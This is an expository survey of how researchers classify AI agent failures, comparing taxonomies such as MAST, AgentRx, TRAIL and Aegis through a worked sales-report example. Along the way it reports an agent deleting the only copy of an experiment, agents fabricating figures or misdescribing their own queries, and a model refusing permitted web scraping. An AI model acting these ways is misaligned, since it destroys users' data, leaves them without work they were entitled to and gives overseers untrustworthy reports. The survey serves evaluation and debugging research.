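# Classifying AI agent failures by the reasoning error behind them

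## What is being classified when an agent fails

Classifying agent failures is a branch of AI evaluation in which researchers read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into types. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or a command line. Developers use the types to decide what to repair, and researchers use them to estimate how an agent will do on tasks it has not yet attempted. Researchers do not agree on what the types should be. They can sort failed runs by the task, by the tool the agent was using, or by the mistaken inference that caused the failure, and each choice puts different runs together. It is not yet known whether sorting by mistaken inference predicts future failures better than sorting by task or tool.

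### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers call the software that turns it into an agent the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out the tool calls the model writes, passes the results back and ends the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is one such harness. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out in its list of definitions.

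In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task, usually in different roles. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system, has five agents, including one that operates a web browser and one that navigates local files. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats such systems as turn-taking, with exactly one agent acting at each step and therefore responsible for it.

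A trace is the record of an agent's run (some papers say trajectory or transcript). It contains the agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into a thought, an action and an observation. Its traces averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and the longest ran to 200. Some logs keep only what the agents wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records everything each agent received before it acted. Without those inputs, it is often hard to judge whether a decision was reasonable.

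### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Most benchmarks grade how a run ends. Rahman and colleagues call the result "a single bit", and very different runs can produce the same bit. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing report. The calculation behind the report may have been too hard for the agent, or the agent may have finished the calculation and stopped before saving the file. A developer who knows only that the report is missing cannot tell which problem to work on.

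A recorded failure may also come entirely from the benchmark or the test setup. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed in that software benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on another benchmark, CORE-Bench. Among other faults, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

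With better tests, a larger share of failures is the agent's own. When Huang and colleagues sorted 940 failures from their own tests, 95.0% were substantive failures by the agent, 3.1% came from the harness and 1.9% from formatting. But they had screened those tests heavily. Over 1,451 rounds of test-building, execution checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model another 638. The 95% figure may not hold for a benchmark without such screening.

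A passing score can also mislead. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Reading the last few steps of a trace does not help much either. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs in the same study, the final step looked correct on its own. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in cloud computing, where models had to find the component that caused a system fault. Because a score for naming the right component does not show how the model found it, the paper also asked models for the path along which the fault had spread and examined their intermediate reasoning.

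### One failed run, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent for its total sales in the third quarter. The instructions tell the agent to compare its order count with the finance team's summary before writing the report.

1. The agent lists the tables in the sales database. The descriptions show that one table, "orders", holds this year's sales and another, "orders archive", holds those of earlier years.
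2. It queries the archive for the third quarter of this year and gets no rows.
3. It queries "orders" instead. The tool returns 1,000 rows, followed by a line stating that 4,212 rows matched.
4. It writes in its reasoning that it now has every order from the quarter.
5. It adds up the 1,000 amounts and gets $2.1 million.
6. It observes that the query ran without an error and skips the comparison with the finance summary.
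7. It writes a report that gives third-quarter sales as $2.1 million.
8. It tells the user that the report is ready.

The true figure is $8.7 million. Failures like this are realistic. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give nearly the same example, in which a data service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar failures in business reporting, such as a query that runs without errors but omits a filter the user asked for.

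The symptom is the visible sign of the failure, here the wrong total in the report. The first mistake is the earliest wrong step. In this case it is step 2, where the agent searched the archive although the descriptions available to it pointed to the other table. The agent recovered at once, and the mistake did not affect the report.

The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have let the run succeed, which here is the error at step 4. If the agent had noticed then that 3,212 rows were missing, it could have fetched them and got the right sum. Carrying out the later check in step 6 would probably have rescued the run too. If that check had been the job of a separate verifying agent, Chen and colleagues would call step 6 decisive, because their rule treats the run as recoverable until the verifier fails to catch the error. Researchers who agree on what happened in a trace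 can therefore blame different steps because they use different rules.

Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. In those failed runs, problems built up gradually, so there may be no decisive step to identify.

"Root cause" is the least settled of these terms. It generally means the earlier error that led to the symptom, such as the misreading at step 4 of the sales run. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) locates it at the first failure from which the agent does not recover, and gives that step one of nine labels. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults in the software of agent systems. There, a root cause is usually a condition in the code, such as mismatched data formats (28.0% of cases)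 or changes in outside software packages (21.9%). Counts of root causes from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

*CodeTracer* (2026) describes a procedure for finding the cause. Annotators start from the failing test and work backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision led to the problem. They stop when the earlier steps contain no errors or only unrelated ones. In the sales run, they would trace the problem from the report to the sum, then to the misreading, and stop there because the detour through the archive is unrelated.

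### Five ways to file the same failure

A grouping key is the property by which a taxonomy sorts failures. The sales run fits under at least five.

| Grouping key | Label for the sales run | Fix it suggests | Where to expect the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sales reporting | Give the agent worked examples of sales reports | Other sales reports |
| Tool | Database query tool | Raise the row limit or rewrite the tool's description | Any job that uses the database |
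| System part | The layer of the harness that passes tool results to the model | Fetch the remaining rows automatically | Any result over the limit, until someone changes the harness |
| Stage | Data gathering | Add a checkpoint before any calculation starts | The data-gathering phase of any job |
| Reasoning error | Treats a partial result as complete | Train or instruct the agent to compare rows received with rows matched | Any task with a visibly partial result, whatever the tool |

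All five labels are true of the run, but they lead to different predictions about later runs. Suppose the same agent gets two new jobs. One is a sales report for a small region with 200 orders, all of which fit in a single result. The other is to count the complaints in a support inbox, where the search tool shows 50 messages and reports a total of 600. Someone who had classified the failure by its task or by the database tool would worry about the sales report but not the inbox, while someone who had classified it by the reasoning error would do the opposite.

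Labeling the failure by system part leads to the same prediction here as labeling it by reasoning error, because the inbox result also exceeds a limit. To separate the two, one would have to run the model in a different harness, keep the result visibly partial, and check whether the model still misreads it. These predictions rest only on reasoning from the labels, and a real agent's behavior could match any of them.

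Published taxonomies do not always classify failures by a single criterion. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, divides them into failures of reasoning, control flow (the order of steps and when the run stops) and action. An action failure may well have begun as a reasoning failure.

### What counts as a reasoning error

A reasoning error is a conclusion or decision that the evidence available to the agent at that step did not support. A description of one should give the evidence the agent had, the conclusion it drew, and why the conclusion does not follow. At step 4 of the sales run, the agent had 1,000 rows and a line showing that 4,212 rows matched. It concluded that it had every order, which does not follow because 1,000 rows are only some of the 4,212 that matched. The agent made another error at step 6. It had an instruction to compare its count with the finance summary,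 and it knew that the query had raised no error message. It decided that the comparison was unnecessary, which does not follow because a query can return only a fraction of the data without raising an error.

The phrase "available at that step" rules out hindsight. Rahman and colleagues likewise count a step as wrong only if it was wrong given what the agent knew then. Applying that standard requires knowing exactly what information reached the model, and harnesses can drop much of it on the way. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this loss in an agent that diagnosed faults from system logs. The agent's harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length before the model saw them. Within the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another, further down the same text, in only 4.7%.

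If the sales agent's harness had cut off the last line of the result in step 3, the agent would have had 1,000 tidy rows and no sign of any others. Steps 4 to 8 could have the same wording, but step 4 would no longer be a reasoning error, though skipping the check still would be. Real cases are less clear because every cut in Sehgal and colleagues' agent also left the data visibly malformed, and an annotator could argue that a careful agent should have noticed.

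The conclusion can be as hard to identify as the evidence. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* mentions runs in which the agent says in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them.

Many failures involve no bad inference. A server may be down, or a user may ask for something that none of the agent's tools can do. Four of the nine categories in Barke and colleagues' taxonomy are mostly of this kind: system failures, requests that no tool supports, requests that lack necessary information, and blocks by safety policies or access restrictions. Together they cover 41% of the failed runs in a set of retail customer-service tasks, 33% in a set of cloud incidents and 30% for Magentic-One, but only 4% in a sample from earlier failure benchmarks. Misreading a tool's output accounts for 20% to 34% of the failed runs in the same four sets. The boundary is not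 always clear, because an agent that acts on a vague request without asking a question has arguably made a poor decision.

Researchers draw the boundary between the agent's faults and outside faults in different places. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judging model to treat a broken environment, a wrong grader or a bad tool as a fault outside the model, even if the agent also made a mistake. *CodeTracer*'s annotators count some setup failures with outside causes against the agent, but only those it could have avoided.

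Both rules are hard to apply when a tool fails silently. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in tools for biology research, and traced 52 of them to the data services and 25 to the code connecting those services to the agent. (They looked for documented gaps, so the proportions do not carry over to agents in general.) An agent can still respond to a silent failure with good or bad reasoning. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 runs ended with a search that returned nothing, but only some of these runs contain a reasoning error. Most answers were hedged, and an agent that cautiously reports finding no rows has done nothing wrong. In 12% of cases, however, the agent made up a figure. One agent repeatedly answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a number that came from no search result.

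### What a useful taxonomy has to do

Categories for agent failures are easy to invent, so any proposed set needs testing. One test is whether different people can apply it consistently. If one annotator files the sales run under "misread a result" and another files it under "skipped a check", counts of either category mean little. Researchers usually report agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance.

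Another test is whether someone can use the categories to predict new failures. They should be able to say which of next week's tasks the agent will get wrong, and be right more often than someone who knows only its overall failure rate. This is harder than describing the sales run accurately after reading it, which anyone can do.

A category may not point to a fix that works. For example, "treats a partial result as complete" suggests telling the agent to compare the rows it received with the rows that matched. If the agent still reports wrong totals after developers add that instruction, either the diagnosis was wrong or the fix was too weak, and developers can't tell which from the category alone.

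## Taxonomies that group failures by system part, stage or task

The trace of a failed run usually shows which agent was acting, which tool it had called and how far the task had got, but working out what the agent wrongly concluded takes more interpretation. Several research groups have built taxonomies mainly from the visible facts. Their categories differ partly because they studied different material, from conversations between agents to bug reports.

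### MAST and failures in teams of agents

Later studies often compare their categories with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of why teams of agents often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. Human experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and described each problem they saw. They then compared the descriptions across traces and merged similar ones, a method known as grounded theory. After several rounds of tightening the definitions, they had 14 failure modes in three groups. A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building agent teams.

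The table gives each mode's share of all failures labeled in those traces. The last column is based on the definition of a reasoning error above, and some of its entries are debatable.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | What the label identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys task specification | 11.8% | A broken instruction |
| | Disobeys role specification | 1.5% | A broken instruction |
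| | Step repetition | 15.7% | A visible pattern |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Missing information |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Close to a reasoning error |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A visible pattern |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Close to a reasoning error |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | A visible pattern |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | A missing message |
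| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Close to a reasoning error |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | An action that departs from the agent's reasoning |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | 6.2% | An outcome |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | A skipped step |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Close to a reasoning error |

On this reading, about 30% of the labels come close to naming a reasoning error. An agent that verifies incorrectly, for example, has wrongly concluded that some work is sound. The most common failure mode, step repetition, only describes what the trace looks like. An agent may repeat a step because it misread the result, the harness dropped the earlier attempt from its context, or nobody told it when to stop.

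More than one label can apply to a single problem. In one trace, a supervising agent kept trying to log in to a service with the wrong kind of username. The agent in charge of the phone app had information about the required format but did not pass it on, which counts as information withholding. The supervisor never asked for it, which counts as failing to seek clarification.

Some of MAST's failure modes also depend on how developers build the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context, and compares its categories with MAST's one by one. Step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset have no counterpart in the paper's categories because they require the agents to share a process. Those three modes make up about a fifth of the labels in the MAST data.

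### Would better models remove these failures?

Cemri and colleagues used their findings to redesign two systems while keeping the same underlying models. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The researchers had seen its product officer end discussions before the agents had dealt with every requirement. They rewrote the role instructions so that only a senior agent could end a conversation, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Another version, which sent work back for review until the technology officer approved it, solved 40.6%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained functions, the best version raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

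The other system solved math word problems using the AG2 framework. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised GPT-4's accuracy on 200 problems from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised GPT-4's accuracy only to 85.5%, but with the newer GPT-4o the two changes helped about equally.

Cemri and colleagues argue from these results that better models alone will not be enough, because if the same model does better in a redesigned team, some of the failures must come from the design. They also point to human organizations, where capable people still fail if the structure around them is poor.

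The experiments show that design matters, though ChatDev's larger gain was five more programs out of 32. Because the researchers held the model fixed, the experiments cannot show how many of the failures a much stronger model would avoid. A better model might detect that another agent had closed a discussion too early, or check its work without being told to. To test the claim, researchers would need to run the original teams, without the repairs, on successive generations of models and count each failure mode.

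### Sorting by part of the system

Shah and colleagues studied software projects rather than traces. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 merged code changes and closed bug reports in 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. Their taxonomy has 34 types of fault in 14 categories, grouped under four parts of an agent system. Unlike MAST, it lists symptoms and root causes separately, with 12 classes of each.

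The largest of the four parts is infrastructure, with 155 faults, such as incompatible software packages and errors that the code fails to handle. Another part, with 86 faults, is called "Agent Reasoning & Control", which could mislead a reader looking for reasoning errors. It covers mistakes in the code around the model, such as a wrong model name in a settings file, an inaccurate count of the text sent to the model, and a loop with a defective stopping rule. None of its categories describes an agent drawing a wrong conclusion. The nearest match is in the list of symptoms, where "agent behaviour anomalies" covers repeated steps, ignored roles and lost context, but accounts for only 24 faults.

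The source material probably explains much of this. Developers can close a bug report by changing code, but when a model misreads a row count, there may be no faulty line to change. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Suggested additions included semantic failures and coordination problems between agents.

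Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems*, also sort by system part, but they worked from failed runs. They studied ten systems on Dify and Coze, platforms where users build agents by connecting blocks on a screen instead of writing a full program. Of their 307 failure logs, 293 came from their own tests and 14 from users who shared them publicly. Three annotators identified the decisive error in each log and developed a list of 16 root causes. Seven belong to a single agent, seven to the workflow connecting the agents, and two to the platform.

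Agent-level failures are the most common. The two most frequent causes, with more than 50 cases each, are "knowledge or reasoning limitation" and poor prompt design. The first mentions reasoning but is too broad to identify a particular error. It could cover an agent that treats a partial result as complete, one that cannot do the algebra and one that lacks a fact.

Ma and colleagues checked their labels for the more common causes by applying each type of repair to failures with each label. The matching repair worked best throughout, rescuing 90.1% of the runs with formatting errors and 96.3% of those with language or encoding defects. Other repairs sometimes worked too. For example, a fix for limited knowledge or reasoning rescued some runs that the annotators had labeled as formatting errors. The labels therefore help in choosing a repair for a run that has already failed, but the experiment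 did not test whether the same agent would fail in the same way on a new task.

### Sorting by stage

A taxonomy can also group failures by the stage of the task at which they occur. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, ran three agent frameworks with two models on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three annotators first agreed to sort the failures into planning, execution and response generation. They then read the logs to develop finer categories, and identified 19 causes.

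Some of these causes describe a poor decision, such as "unrealistic planning", which means that the planner wrote steps the other agents could not carry out. Other labels don't identify the decision behind the failure. One agent had to count the functions listed on a web page, and its code counted every instance of a certain HTML tag. The agent had assumed that the page used the tag only for functions, but pages often use it for other things. Lu and colleagues describe this as a flawed assumption but classify the run under faulty code in the execution stage.

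Another agent was looking for a single data point and got an error because of an extra space in a column name. It tried to retrieve the whole row instead, got an empty result, and kept failing until it ran out of turns. This run is labeled "maximum rounds exceeded", under response generation. Both agents seem to have assumed, without checking, how their data was laid out. A taxonomy based on reasoning errors might group them together, but here they fall into different stages.

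In the same experiments, all three frameworks solved more tasks with GPT-4o mini than with the larger GPT-4o. In the logs, GPT-4o made valid plans and then stopped, either to ask for a confirmation it did not need or because its safety training led it to refuse web scraping. A more capable model can therefore do worse in a harness that handles its behavior badly, as Cemri and colleagues would expect.

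Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, divide an agent's work into gathering information and using it. They analyzed 142 failed traces from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, file handling, customer-relationship software and medical records. To locate each failure, they broke the task into subtasks, such as "retrieve the user's reservations" or "find the cheapest flight", and labeled the first subtask that went wrong. They ignored slips that the agent corrected and that did not affect the result.

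Their taxonomy has six failure modes:

- State-space navigation failure: the agent does not find all the data it needs.
- State awareness failure: the agent is wrong about where it is, for instance which folder it is working in.
- Tool output processing failure: the agent has the right data but compares, adds, selects or sorts it incorrectly.
- Domain rule violation: the agent breaks a rule such as an airline's change policy, or wrongly decides that the rule forbids a permitted action.
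- User instruction following failure: the agent does not do what the user specifically asked.
- Resource exhaustion: the agent reaches its limit on turns or text.

State awareness failure refers to a mistaken belief, so it is close to a reasoning error. Domain rule violation is also close to one when an agent tells a customer that an eligible ticket cannot be upgraded. Resource exhaustion is purely an outcome. Song and colleagues allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task, and some runs that reached a limit might have succeeded or failed for another reason if it had been higher.

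State awareness failures made up 23% of failures on file tasks for GPT-4.1 and 29% for its smaller version, but only 10% for o3, a model trained to reason at length. This is weak evidence that stronger reasoning removes some kinds of failure, because a category's share can also fall when other failures become more common.

Song and colleagues also tested why agents failed at operations as simple as taking an average. When they gave the model only the relevant numbers, it consistently got the answer right. They conclude that the surrounding instructions and tool outputs had distracted it. The label "tool output processing failure" therefore correctly identifies the step where the agents failed, but an engineer could wrongly infer from it that the model can't do arithmetic.

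### The sales run under two of the schemes

In the earlier example, an agent reported $2.1 million in sales after adding up 1,000 of 4,212 orders. Under the *Aegis* scheme, its detour through the archive does not count because the agent corrected it. The first subtask it failed was retrieving the quarter's orders, which suggests a state-space navigation failure. Song and colleagues describe a very similar case from the medical benchmark, in which a tool returned only part of a patient's record by default and agents often carried on without realizing that anything was missing.

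Their remedy was to have the tool report how many records existed and how many the agent had received. The sales agent already had that information in the line stating that 4,212 rows matched, but misread it. An agent that received no sign of missing records may have reasoned correctly from what it had, yet both runs could get the same label. An annotator could also file the sales run under tool output processing, because the agent misread a line it had received. That label suggests a different remedy, letting the database compute the total.

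MAST is meant for teams of agents, so suppose one agent fetches the orders and another writes the report. Skipping the comparison with the finance summary counts as "no or incomplete verification". It also counts as disobeying the task specification, since the instructions required the comparison. The misreading at step 4 has no obvious category. Reasoning–action mismatch does not fit, because the agent believed it had every order and acted on that belief.

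An engineer using the MAST labels would probably add a reliable check before the report goes out. The check would catch this error and wrong totals with different causes, such as a duplicated table or a bad date filter. But the engineer would learn little from the labels about whether the agent will misread the next partial result when there is no check.

### Most of the schemes mix their grouping keys

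Each taxonomy has a main principle, but most also contain categories of another kind.

| Taxonomy | Sorts mainly by | Category closest to a reasoning error | Category that names only an outcome or a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Aspect of the team's design and work | Incorrect verification | Step repetition |
| Shah and colleagues | System part | None among the fault types | Tool invocation |
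| Ma and colleagues | Level of the system | Knowledge or reasoning limitation | Loops and deadlock |
| Lu and colleagues | Stage | Unrealistic planning | Maximum rounds exceeded |
| Song and colleagues | Gathering or using information | State awareness failure | Resource exhaustion |

The mixture makes counts hard to interpret. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a file did not save, writes it again and again, and runs out of turns. It has made a reasoning error, repeated a step and exhausted its budget. If annotators can apply only one label, the count for each category depends on which of these descriptions they prefer. If they can apply several, one mistake adds to several counts.

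Real failures do not always fit one category, either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents that estimate probabilities, and matches their failures to MAST. In one team, members' criticism crowded out a correct minority view, and this failure fit under inter-agent misalignment. In another, members adjusted their estimates until they converged on a middle value, and this failure did not fit any single mode cleanly.

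Some overlap with taxonomies of reasoning errors may be unavoidable. *AgentDebug* is one of those taxonomies, but it has a category for system-level operations as well as categories for memory, reflection, planning and action.

### Reasons to sort by part, stage or task

Labels of this kind are often easy to read from a log. In the sample that Shah and colleagues studied, 26 of 28 failures to install a software package had the same root cause, a change in outside software, so an engineer who sees that symptom knows where to look first. Odd behavior by the agent is a much weaker clue to its cause. The most common cause, the difficulty of keeping track of the agent's state, explained 12 of 24 cases.

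Some failures are also easier to see in logs than others. Ma and colleagues introduced one fault at a time into their systems. Formatting errors stopped the run in 78.3% of cases. Knowledge or reasoning limitations stopped it in only 2.1%, but led to a poor result in another 72.5%. A team that collects failures by looking for crashes will therefore miss most of those that begin with bad reasoning.

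When a label names a part, a company also knows which engineer should deal with the problem. Song and colleagues improved their results by changing only the tools, not the model or its prompts. In 30 medical tasks with GPT-4.1, reporting the number of missing records cut navigation failures from ten to zero, but four runs then hit the resource limit because the agents were reading much more data. But violations of airline rules stayed at three, although the researchers had added checks aimed at them.

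They also tested the changes on 100 tasks they had not used to design them. Success rates rose by 7.0% on average, compared with 11.8% on the tasks they had studied. This is evidence that a diagnosis based on the environment can help with new tasks. But the new tasks used the same five environments and tools, so the result does not show what the agents would do with partial data from an unfamiliar tool.

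A system label also suits failures that involve no bad inference, such as a workflow that connects two agents with incompatible formats. An annotator who looked for an agent's mistaken conclusion in such a run would waste time and might invent one.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a team's configuration might predict which group of MAST failures to expect. Agents that all criticize one another would tend toward misalignment, while a pipeline in which nobody can check earlier work would tend toward verification failures. This is plausible, but the researchers based the proposal on cases they had already seen. To test it, they would need to predict the failures of new teams before running them.

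None of these taxonomies groups failures mainly by task, but in their data the type of task predicts the type of failure quite well. Navigation failures made up at least 90% of the medical failures for each of the three models that Song and colleagues tested. In retail, 88% of GPT-4.1's failures were what they call exploitation failures, meaning the misuse of information already gathered.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. Every medical task used the same record tool with the same default limit, so the tool could be responsible rather than anything about medicine. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that badly arranged dependencies between agents were more common on Coze than on Dify, but traced most of the difference to two very long workflows. To separate the effect of the task from that of the tool, researchers would have to give agents medical records through a tool that returns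 everything, and retail orders through one that returns only the first page.

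## Taxonomies that group failures by reasoning error

A taxonomy based on reasoning errors should put the misread sales query and a misread inbox search in the same category, even though the tasks and tools differ. Several published schemes partly group failures this way. Some name only the part of the agent's work that went wrong, such as memory or planning, while others describe the faulty conclusion itself.

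### Memory, planning and other functions

*AgentDebug* introduces AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts failures into five groups: memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. The first four correspond to modules that developers often build into agents. In the reflection module, for example, the agent reviews its progress. The paper's annotated runs come from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online store) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant, many of which need web searches or files).

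A developer given only one of the five group names would know roughly where to look but not what wrong conclusion the agent drew. In the sales run, an annotator could blame reflection, because the agent misjudged whether it had all the data, or planning, because it decided to skip the comparison with the finance summary.

*OSReward* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. It has a tighter definition of a reasoning-and-planning error, in which the agent perceives the screen correctly and has the full history, but "the thinking itself is at fault". This is close to the definition of a reasoning error used here. However, the category also includes repetitive loops and missing knowledge of the software, which may not involve a bad inference.

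Misreading text on the screen counts as a perception error instead. The sales agent's failure would get that label if the agent had worked from a screenshot and missed the line stating that 4,212 rows matched. The category is separate because a model that fails to extract text from an image never really receives the evidence.

*Diagnosing with Insights* lists ten failure modes, and two of its reasoning failures make a similar distinction for text. "Insufficient context" means that the model's input lacked essential information, while "context miss" means that the agent overlooked essential information in its history. The sales run is a context miss, while the version in which the harness cuts off the row count is a case of insufficient context. A context miss suggests a repair to the agent's behavior, and insufficient context suggests a repair to the harness.

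### TRAIL and its reasoning branch

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labeled every error they found in 148 traces, including errors that did not decide the outcome. Most of the traces come from GAIA, where a manager agent directed a search agent. The rest come from a single agent repairing software. The annotators found 841 errors, or 5.68 per trace, and sorted them into three branches:

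- Reasoning: made-up facts or tool results, poor information retrieval, misread tool outputs, misunderstood problems, wrong choices of tool, formatting errors and ignored instructions.
- Planning and coordination: lost context, needless repetition of tool calls, drifting from the goal and poor management of subtasks.
- System execution: wrong tool definitions, missing credentials, rate limits, timeouts and similar faults.

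The reasoning branch covers much more than reasoning errors. Formatting errors and ignored instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors, about 42%. Deshpande and colleagues take the high number of output errors as a sign that models struggle with high-level reasoning, but an agent can reason correctly and still leave out a closing bracket. About 44% of the errors in this group had a low impact. The researchers also added instructions to the software agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, so some of the count reflects the design of the experiment.

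Individual cases can also fit more than one branch. One agent printed a complete document although its instructions limited printed output to 500 characters. The annotators filed this under lost context, in the planning branch, but it could equally count as an ignored instruction. Another agent wrote that it would call the search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. The annotators labeled this a wrong choice of tool, in the reasoning branch, although the agent had chosen the right tool and failed to use it. Rahman and colleagues' taxonomy, which has 88 categories in ten families, includes a separate category for actions that do not carry out the agent's own correct intention.

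The planning branch probably contains some reasoning errors as well, hidden under "resource abuse", which, like MAST's step repetition, records only a visible pattern.

Deshpande and colleagues also asked language models to find and classify the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested in 2025, had a joint accuracy (the right place and the right category) of 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the software traces. It scored 0.67 out of 1 for recognizing misread tool outputs, while nearly every model scored zero for lost context. An annotator can check a misreading against the original output, but lost context may not be visible in any single step.

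### AgentRx's nine categories and their yes/no questions

AgentRx allows only one label for each failed run, so its categories need clear boundaries. Barke and colleagues wrote a checklist of yes/no questions for each category, which their judging model answers before choosing a label. The model can also consult a log of automatically detected rule violations. The table covers the five categories that concern the agent's own conduct rather than outside obstacles.

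| Category | Questions, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Is the agent pursuing the right goal? Did it have the information it needed? Did it skip, reorder or add a step? |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Is the agent pursuing a different goal or breaking a key constraint? Is the cause a misunderstanding rather than missing information? |
| Invention of new information | Can you point to the invented, altered or omitted claim? Is it absent from everything the agent had seen? Did the agent rely on it? |
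| Misinterpretation of tool output | Did the agent receive relevant output? Did it draw a conclusion from it? Does the conclusion contradict the output, omit a crucial part or contain a clear logical error? |
| Invalid invocation | Did the tool report a malformed request? Can you rule out a network fault or a blocked login? |

The first two categories differ in whether the agent has the right plan. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one of two orders. If the agent plans to cancel both, it has misunderstood the request. If it plans to cancel the right order but skips the confirmation that company policy requires, it has departed from a correct plan.

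Under this scheme, step 4 of the sales run is a misinterpretation of tool output, but the answers to all three questions for invention are also yes. The claim "I have every order" is easy to identify, nothing the agent had seen supports it, and the agent relied on it. Misinterpretation fits better because its definition explicitly includes agents that consider only part of an output. Other cases are harder to decide. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. Barke and colleagues call this invention, but it would be misinterpretation if the agent had formed the same belief by misreading an error message.

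Skipping the finance check at step 6 is an adherence failure. Answering the questions shows that the agent had what it needed and left out a required step, but not why. So an agent that decides a check is unnecessary gets the same label as one that simply leaves it out.

Barke and colleagues developed the categories from retail customer service, cloud incidents and Magentic-One's web and file tasks. They then froze the definitions and used them to label 45 traces from earlier collections, which included software development and mathematics. This is evidence that annotators can use the categories in new domains, but not that a given agent repeats its errors from one domain to the next.

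### Sixteen reasoning failures in cloud diagnosis

Riddell and colleagues studied a single kind of task and described the reasoning in more detail. When one component of a cloud application breaks, the problem often spreads and sets off alarms far from the source. Their agents received the alarms and had to rank the three most likely causes. Each answer had to include a component, a type of fault, an explanation and the path along which the problem had spread. The 300 faults came from two test applications, MicroSS and Online Boutique.

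The researchers tried to remove sources of failure other than the model's reasoning. They turned the raw monitoring data into alerts beforehand and gave the agents a map of how the components were connected, along with six simple tools for looking things up. The agents did not write code or work with other agents.

The study tested six open models with between 3 and 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered in a single pass without tools. All except DeepSeek-R1, which could not call tools, also ran in two agent setups. In one, called ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls. In the other, it wrote a plan first and revised it along the way. The 48,000 runs took a total of 228 days of computing time.

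The tasks were hard for these models, all now far behind the leading ones. The best model, the larger Qwen 3, included the right component and fault type among its three answers for up to 36% of the MicroSS faults and 9% of the Online Boutique faults. Random guessing would score 6% and 0.4%, respectively.

To build the taxonomy, Riddell and colleagues read 30 outputs and listed recurring problems. They refined the list over seven rounds. In each round, a person and a language model labeled 20 new outputs in parallel. The final list has 16 failure modes in three groups.

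| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence; temporal misordering; spurious causal attribution; evidential insufficiency; anchoring bias; invalid inference pattern; internal contradiction |
| Specific to fault diagnosis | Metric interpretation error; confused provenance; unjustified instance specificity; arbitrary evidence selection |
| Procedural | Failure to update belief; simulation or role confusion; excessive speculation; repetition or failure to resume; arithmetic error |

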